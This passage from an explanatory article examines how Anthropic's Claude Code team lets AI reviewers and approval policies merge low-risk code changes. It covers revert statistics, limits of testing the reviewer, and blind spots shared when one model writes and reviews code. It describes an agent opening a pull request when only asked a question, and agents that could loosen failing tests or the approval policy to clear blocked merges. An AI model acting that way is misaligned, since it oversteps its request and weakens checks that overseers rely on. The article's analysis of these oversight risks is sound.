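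The courier note is an ordinary product change, so one person would have to approve it. If the developer put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without new code, it might be rated low and merge without approval, although the 60 lines would be nearly identical. That makes sense if the rating measures how much harm a change can do before someone stops it. Osmani had already argued in *Agentic Code Review* that the review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius". But somebody eventually turns the flag on for customers, and that person will probably judge how the notes box behaves without reading the code.

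Approved changes go into a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest shared code because two changes that pass separately can fail together. Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first. The release then goes to a channel for people who want the latest version, and later to the stable channel. The change's author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for problems and can turn off a flag or revert the change. The team's rule is "you land it, you own it", so whoever merged a change normally fixes it.

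### Scoring the automated reviewer

If nobody reads a low-risk change, a lot depends on how many faults the AI reviewer catches. The team built a test set from pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, and engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and its location. The team scores the reviewer on this set every day, and again whenever they change its prompts, tools or model.

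This is close to a planted-fault experiment, which studies of human reviewers mostly lack, because the team knows which faults were there. But the set contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a reviewer could score well on it and still miss a kind of fault that nobody at Anthropic has recognised yet.

One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. When the team traced the places the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% were in code that had been there since the first review. The first review had missed many bugs, and each later round found a few more of them.

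The team responded by changing the rules for repeat reviews, and paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Those numbers would also improve if the reviewer reported fewer bugs, so the team tracks the share of known bugs the reviewer catches along with the number of rounds, and gives priority to catching bugs.

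In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated reviewers found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. The Cisco study found the same pattern among human reviewers, which many people attributed to fatigue. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic assigns more agents to larger changes. So either large changes contain fewer faults per line, or automated reviewers also miss a larger share of them, for reasons other than fatigue.

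Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but someone who ignores a wrong comment doesn't necessarily mark it.

### What the falling revert rate can't show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts probably still rose slightly. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert rate would mean 2,000 merges and 60 reverts in September.

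A change in the mix of work could produce the same result. Suppose half of June's 1,000 pull requests were risky, with 9% reverted, and half were trivial, with 1% reverted, for a total of 50 reverts. If all the growth by September came from trivial changes, 500 risky changes would still produce 45 reverts and 1,500 trivial ones would produce 15, for a total of 60 in 2,000. The revert rate would fall 40%, from 5% to 3%, although neither the code nor the reviewing had improved. Agents make small corrections easier, so some shift of this kind is likely, though there's no sign of how large it was.

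The revert rate also misses problems that the team fixes in other ways. If the courier note ran off the parcel labels, the shop would probably repair the label program and keep the note, without reverting anything. Turning off a flag also stops the harm without a revert, so a team that puts more of its work behind flags could see its revert rate fall while making just as many mistakes. People had also had less time to find problems in the September changes than in the June ones.

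The team tracks incidents as well as reverts, but the main result covers only reverts. There is also no comparison group, and during those months Anthropic's models changed and the team was revising its review process. Better models may have written better code, which would have lowered the revert rate under almost any system of approval. Even so, the figures make a sudden collapse in code quality unlikely, because it would probably have raised the revert rate.

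An earlier failure shows that human approval didn't always catch faults either. Tenki, a cloud company, quotes Anthropic's analysis of three product changes that had made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. One introduced a bug in how the tool stored the model's earlier reasoning, and the bug got through "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Another change lowered scores on Anthropic's tests by 3% and stayed in the product for four days. Neither change made the program crash, and people usually notice a fault when it causes a crash.

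The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that would require more human approvals if reverts or incidents rose. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. Until then, someone has to notice a rise on the dashboard, decide that it is real and change the rules.

### Thirty thousand merges a day

Claude Code has its own repository, but most of Anthropic's code is in one very large shared project. The number of changes merged there each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending one minute reading each change would take 500 hours a day, the full working day of about 62 people. At the rough pace of 400 lines an hour used earlier, a person would read about seven lines in that minute.

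The growth overwhelmed the software that stored the code, so seven engineers built a replacement called Scion in five months. They still review every change to it, but according to their account, quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, they "examine the intent of the change as opposed to reading every line of code". Although they all rate Claude as better than themselves at writing code, they often had to tell it "no" because it broke a basic constraint of the system or built protection against hypothetical problems.

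Claude Code users treat plans in a similar way, rejecting them far more often than commands. The seven engineers had designed the system, so they could recognise a change that didn't belong in it. Reviewing intent is much less likely to catch a one-line mistake, such as limiting a courier note to 20 characters instead of 200. The team relies on tests to catch such mistakes, and says Scion is among the best-tested code its members have worked on.

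According to @IT, a merge queue that locks the whole project doesn't work when thousands of changes arrive at once, so Anthropic concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before the software goes into use. Claude repairs the conflicts that result. Code can therefore enter the shared project before some of the checks that a smaller team would run first. The Claude Code team still repeats its checks before merging, so its revert figures are of little use for judging the 30,000.

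Anthropic's managers describe the human role in different ways. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, while engineers set the intent and own "final approval". But on the Claude Code team, low-risk changes need no human approval. Both can be true if owning approval means being responsible for the result, which is a weaker commitment than looking at the change.

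In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung wants people involved in the Claude Code team's work where their expertise matters, such as lawyers on legal risk, security specialists on sensitive code, and designers on questions of taste. She expects this list to change as models improve.

### Claude Ship

In March, Anthropic said that its Code Review product wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, a package that can approve them. It includes Code Review, an agent called PR Steward that fixes failed tests and merge conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments, and Claude Approvals, which applies the team's policy file.

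PR Steward can fix a problem before the author sees it. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) writes that when a reviewer finds a problem, an agent on his team often fixes it before the author returns to the pull request. He finds this more productive and enjoyable than switching between small tasks. But if a colleague objects that the courier note will overflow the labels, the author may return to a finished repair and never think about labels. PR Steward leaves a comment listing what it changed and how to undo it, and it can't approve or merge anything.

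Help Net Security describes a case at Anthropic in which a product manager asked Claude Tag whether a fix was already underway for documentation that a customer had misunderstood. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction, though the manager had only asked a question. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, a documentation reviewer signed off, and it passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. That seems a reasonable amount of human involvement for a correction to a help page, where an error would have been easy to reverse.

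A policy can also use classifiers that the team describes in ordinary language. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that teams can decide whether the author counts as one of the required human approvers. If the shop requires one person and counts the author, the developer who asked for the courier note satisfies the rule alone. Companies that need two people responsible for a change have to prevent this. Anthropic advises teams that use AI in review to protect the shared code by requiring approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for that part of the project.

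Anthropic warns that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reported. The company recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, where Claude Approvals reports what it would have decided while people still approve changes.

That is good advice, but it takes a lot of changes to show that a rule is safe. If a team checks *n* changes that the rule would have approved and finds no bad ones, it can be about 95% confident that the rate of bad approvals is below 3/*n*. After 100 clean changes, the rate could still be as high as 3%. To rule out a rate of one bad approval in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean changes, which would take almost six years if it merges ten low-risk changes a week. The calculation also assumes that people would have recognised bad changes and weren't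 influenced by seeing the tool's decision.

Anthropic advertises Claude Ship with the June-to-September results, while acknowledging that Claude's review was one layer of a broader process. Customers get the reviewer, the agent that makes repairs and the approval rules, but not the thousands of employees who try each version first. They may also lack feature flags, staged releases or an engineer watching the dashboard. A small company that copies only the approval policy would be taking a bigger risk than Anthropic's team did.

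### What a person inspects when she approves a rule

The shop's rule, which lets small changes to the order form merge without human approval, takes ten seconds to read, but judging it requires imagining the changes it will let through, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Like a plan, a rule can be compared with what people want. But a plan leads to one piece of work, which the developer will usually see within the hour, while changes may still be merging under a rule a year after its author has left.

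She could instead inspect the rule's consequences. Observe-only mode lists the changes the rule would have approved, and reading 20 of them would probably tell her more than rereading the rule. After the rule takes effect, she could keep reading a random sample. If one in 50 of the shop's unread changes were harmful, a sample of 50 would include at least one harmful change about 64% of the time, though she would still have to recognise it.

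People are likely to notice that a rule is too strict sooner than they notice that it is too loose. Developers complain the same day when they have to wait for approvals they consider pointless. With a rule that is too loose, work goes faster until something breaks, and even then the team may blame the change instead of the rule. Over time this would push teams towards looser rules, even if nobody chose that. When Anthropic reviews an incident, it asks which layer should have caught the problem, which is a sensible way to counter this pressure.

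The policy is also a file in the project, so a pull request can change it. Unless a rule protects that file, an agent trying to clear a blocked merge might propose a looser policy, and a hurried developer might accept it as part of a larger diff. Requiring two people to approve any change to the policy would help prevent this and add little work, because policies should rarely change.

Noticing a loose rule also depends on knowing how the software fits together. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) discusses the team's claim that nobody keeps the whole codebase in their head or needs to. When people want to understand part of it, they ask Claude, which takes a few minutes to explain the code as it is that day. That works for someone who knows what to ask. But if nobody reads changes, fewer people will know the code well enough to remember, without being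 asked, which other parts a change could affect.

### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

In Anthropic's post, every reviewer is Claude, which also wrote most of the code. The second agent starts without the first one's conversation, so it won't inherit mistaken assumptions from it. But if the model tends to overlook something, a fresh copy will probably overlook it too.

Suppose one review misses 30% of bugs. If reviews were independent, three would together miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But suppose the model never notices 20% of bugs, and each review has a one in eight chance of missing any of the others. One review would still miss 30%, but three would miss just over 20%, because the extra reviews would catch nearly all the other bugs and none of those the model never notices.

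The vote doesn't help with this, because agents vote on findings that another agent has already made. Voting can remove a false alarm but can't find a bug that all of them missed, and it might drop a real bug that only one agent understood.

Paddo tested whether other models would do better. Between 20 September and 27 October, Grok, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 the bug was serious. One such bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

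These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of a single pull request. Some code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude had been working at a medium effort setting. Claude might have found some of these bugs by looking again, and paddo did not run the test in reverse, with Claude checking what the others had passed. Because Claude decided which findings were real, it may also have discarded some that it couldn't understand.

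Paddo's repeated tests on old changes are better evidence that models have lasting blind spots. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at different effort settings, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another change, no model succeeded, so mixing models isn't a complete solution either.

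The software company Assembled does use two models to replace a human approver for low-risk changes. According to its *Code review bottlenecks*, Assembled began by automatically approving pull requests that changed only tests, which it considered the safest experiment. This was less safe than it sounds, because an agent could loosen a failing test, and every later change would then have to pass a weaker check. Only a handful of pull requests a week qualified, so the experiment made little difference. Assembled then built a system in which Codex and Claude Code separately review each low-risk pull request.

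Finding a bug helps only if it leads to a good repair. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent wrote code, a second commented on it and a third acted on the comments. On a set of Python tasks, the average score didn't change significantly, although the reviewer raised legitimate issues. The result dates from April 2026, so current models may do better. The Claude Code team has seen a related problem. Coding agents respond even to trivial comments, and every response sets off another review, whereas a human author can ignore a comment they disagree with.
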